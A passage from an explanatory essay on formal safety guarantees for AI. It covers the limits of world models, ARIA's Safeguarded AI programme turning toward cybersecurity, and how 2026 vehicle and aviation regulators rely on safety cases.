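The argument is much weaker at a busy crossing, where the model has to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the model a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the verifier to check all of them. This keeps the model sound, but a robot that allows for every path a pedestrian could take may never cross. The builder can get it moving by including only what people normally do, but then someone has to show that people stay within that set, and the evidence for that is statistical. The objection that the problem has only moved is hard to answer here, because showing that people stay within the set is about as difficult as the original problem.

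In some environments, nobody can write down the constraint. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a rule such as "never give harmful advice" would need a very detailed world model and a definition of harm. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that DNA synthesis machines should prove their products safe for humans, but Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. It would be much easier to verify that a machine makes only sequences on an approved list, but people would still have to decide which sequences are safe, and the proof would cover only whether the machine keeps to the list.

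The reply about dangerous AI does not close this gap. An AI can carry out a plan with a model that is usually right because it can correct mistakes along the way, but a proof needs bounds that hold even in rare cases. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, similarly distinguishes prediction from assurance. A model may learn that poor visibility goes with more collisions without being able to show how safety would change if visibility worsened during a journey. Zou also notes that learned world models usually do not explicitly represent operating limits or bounds on uncertainty.

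Every approach makes assumptions, which is a good reason to write them down. But this does not show that anyone can justify them, so it is a better argument for using the method than for using the word "guaranteed".

### How ARIA's programme changed course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder, planned the largest test of these ideas on physical systems. Its £59m Safeguarded AI programme started under David Dalrymple, the paper's first author. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (August 2024), offered £5.4m to about ten teams for pilot projects in areas such as power grids, transport and robots that work near people. A second phase was to give two to four teams about £8m more, and ARIA hoped an operator would be using such a system by 2028.

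ARIA limited the call to problems that resemble the narrow machines described above. Applicants had to choose a domain that scientists already understood in principle and whose behaviour was not too sensitive to its starting conditions. ARIA excluded verified software because AI researchers already considered it possible and valuable.

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained why the agency had stopped an £18m competition to develop specialised machine learning for the programme. General AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities. ARIA would instead expand its mathematical toolkit, which would no longer focus narrowly on controlling physical systems.

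ARIA next decided not to go ahead with the second phase of the cyber-physical applications, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. Existing pilots would run to their planned end, and a few might get extensions. ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to deploy powerful AI than general access through a chat interface. It gave up the plan because AI had advanced faster than it had projected, high-risk models had become openly available, and it judged that cybersecurity needed the tools more urgently.

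Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, confirms the change in the new *Safeguarded AI* programme thesis of May 2026. She makes cybersecurity the initial focus and leaves energy, transport and medical devices until the tools have matured. She also thinks timely international agreement on verified "gatekeepers" for AI is less likely than before. The programme ends in late 2027, and whether to open another call for applications that year is still undecided. The current call on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page is for security-critical software only.

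ARIA gives timing and urgency as its reasons for the change of plan, and it ended the work before teams would have built deployable systems, so the change is not evidence that the cyber-physical approach failed. But the demonstration sceptics were asking for is unlikely to come from this programme soon. Software also suits formal proof better than physical systems do. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks on real systems, among them a manned helicopter. Those proofs were about code, so they did not depend on a model of the air around the helicopter.

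### What regulators accept in 2026

Regulators have to decide about learned components before this dispute is settled. For road vehicles, they have chosen the safety case, also called an assurance case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes it as a structured argument, based on evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough for the market. A main claim, such as "the robot is acceptably safe in this warehouse", is supported by narrower claims, each with its own evidence. The robot's contracts would provide much of this structure. The proof would support the claim about the guard, the brake tests would support the assumed braking rate, and the recordings would support the claim about the camera.

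On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. A summary of the proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the evidence: a safety management system, a safety case, tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitoring after the vehicles enter service. UN News (2026) adds that auditors must check the safety management system and that simulators must meet strict credibility criteria.

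The rules set no single score that a vehicle must reach. When the drafts came before the forum in March, Japan's representative explained that they relied more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A formal proof can be part of such a case, but it would have to be combined with road tests and service records. This approach suits learned perception, for which a manufacturer may have good statistics but no worst-case bound. It also leaves much to the assessors' judgement.

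The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still writing its rules for AI. Its proposal NPA 2025-07 contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA links the proposal to the requirements of the EU's AI Act and expects it to maintain the current level of safety. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work with them. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) described its approach as risk-based and covering a system's whole life cycle, and its more detailed guidance was still a proposal.

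A builder who wants to put a neural network in an aircraft therefore doesn't yet have a finished European standard for how much evidence is enough. ASTM's practice for run-time assurance offers another approach, in which the strongest evidence concerns the guard and the backup controller instead of the network.

Regulatory approval does not prove that an automated road vehicle is safe either. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, calls the UN rules the start of an evolving framework and not a definitive validation of the technology. Monitoring in service can also invalidate a safety case. If reports show that a camera misjudges distances in low winter sun more often than expected from its calibration, the manufacturer has lost the evidence for one of its assumptions and has to restrict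 the operating conditions or repair the safety argument.
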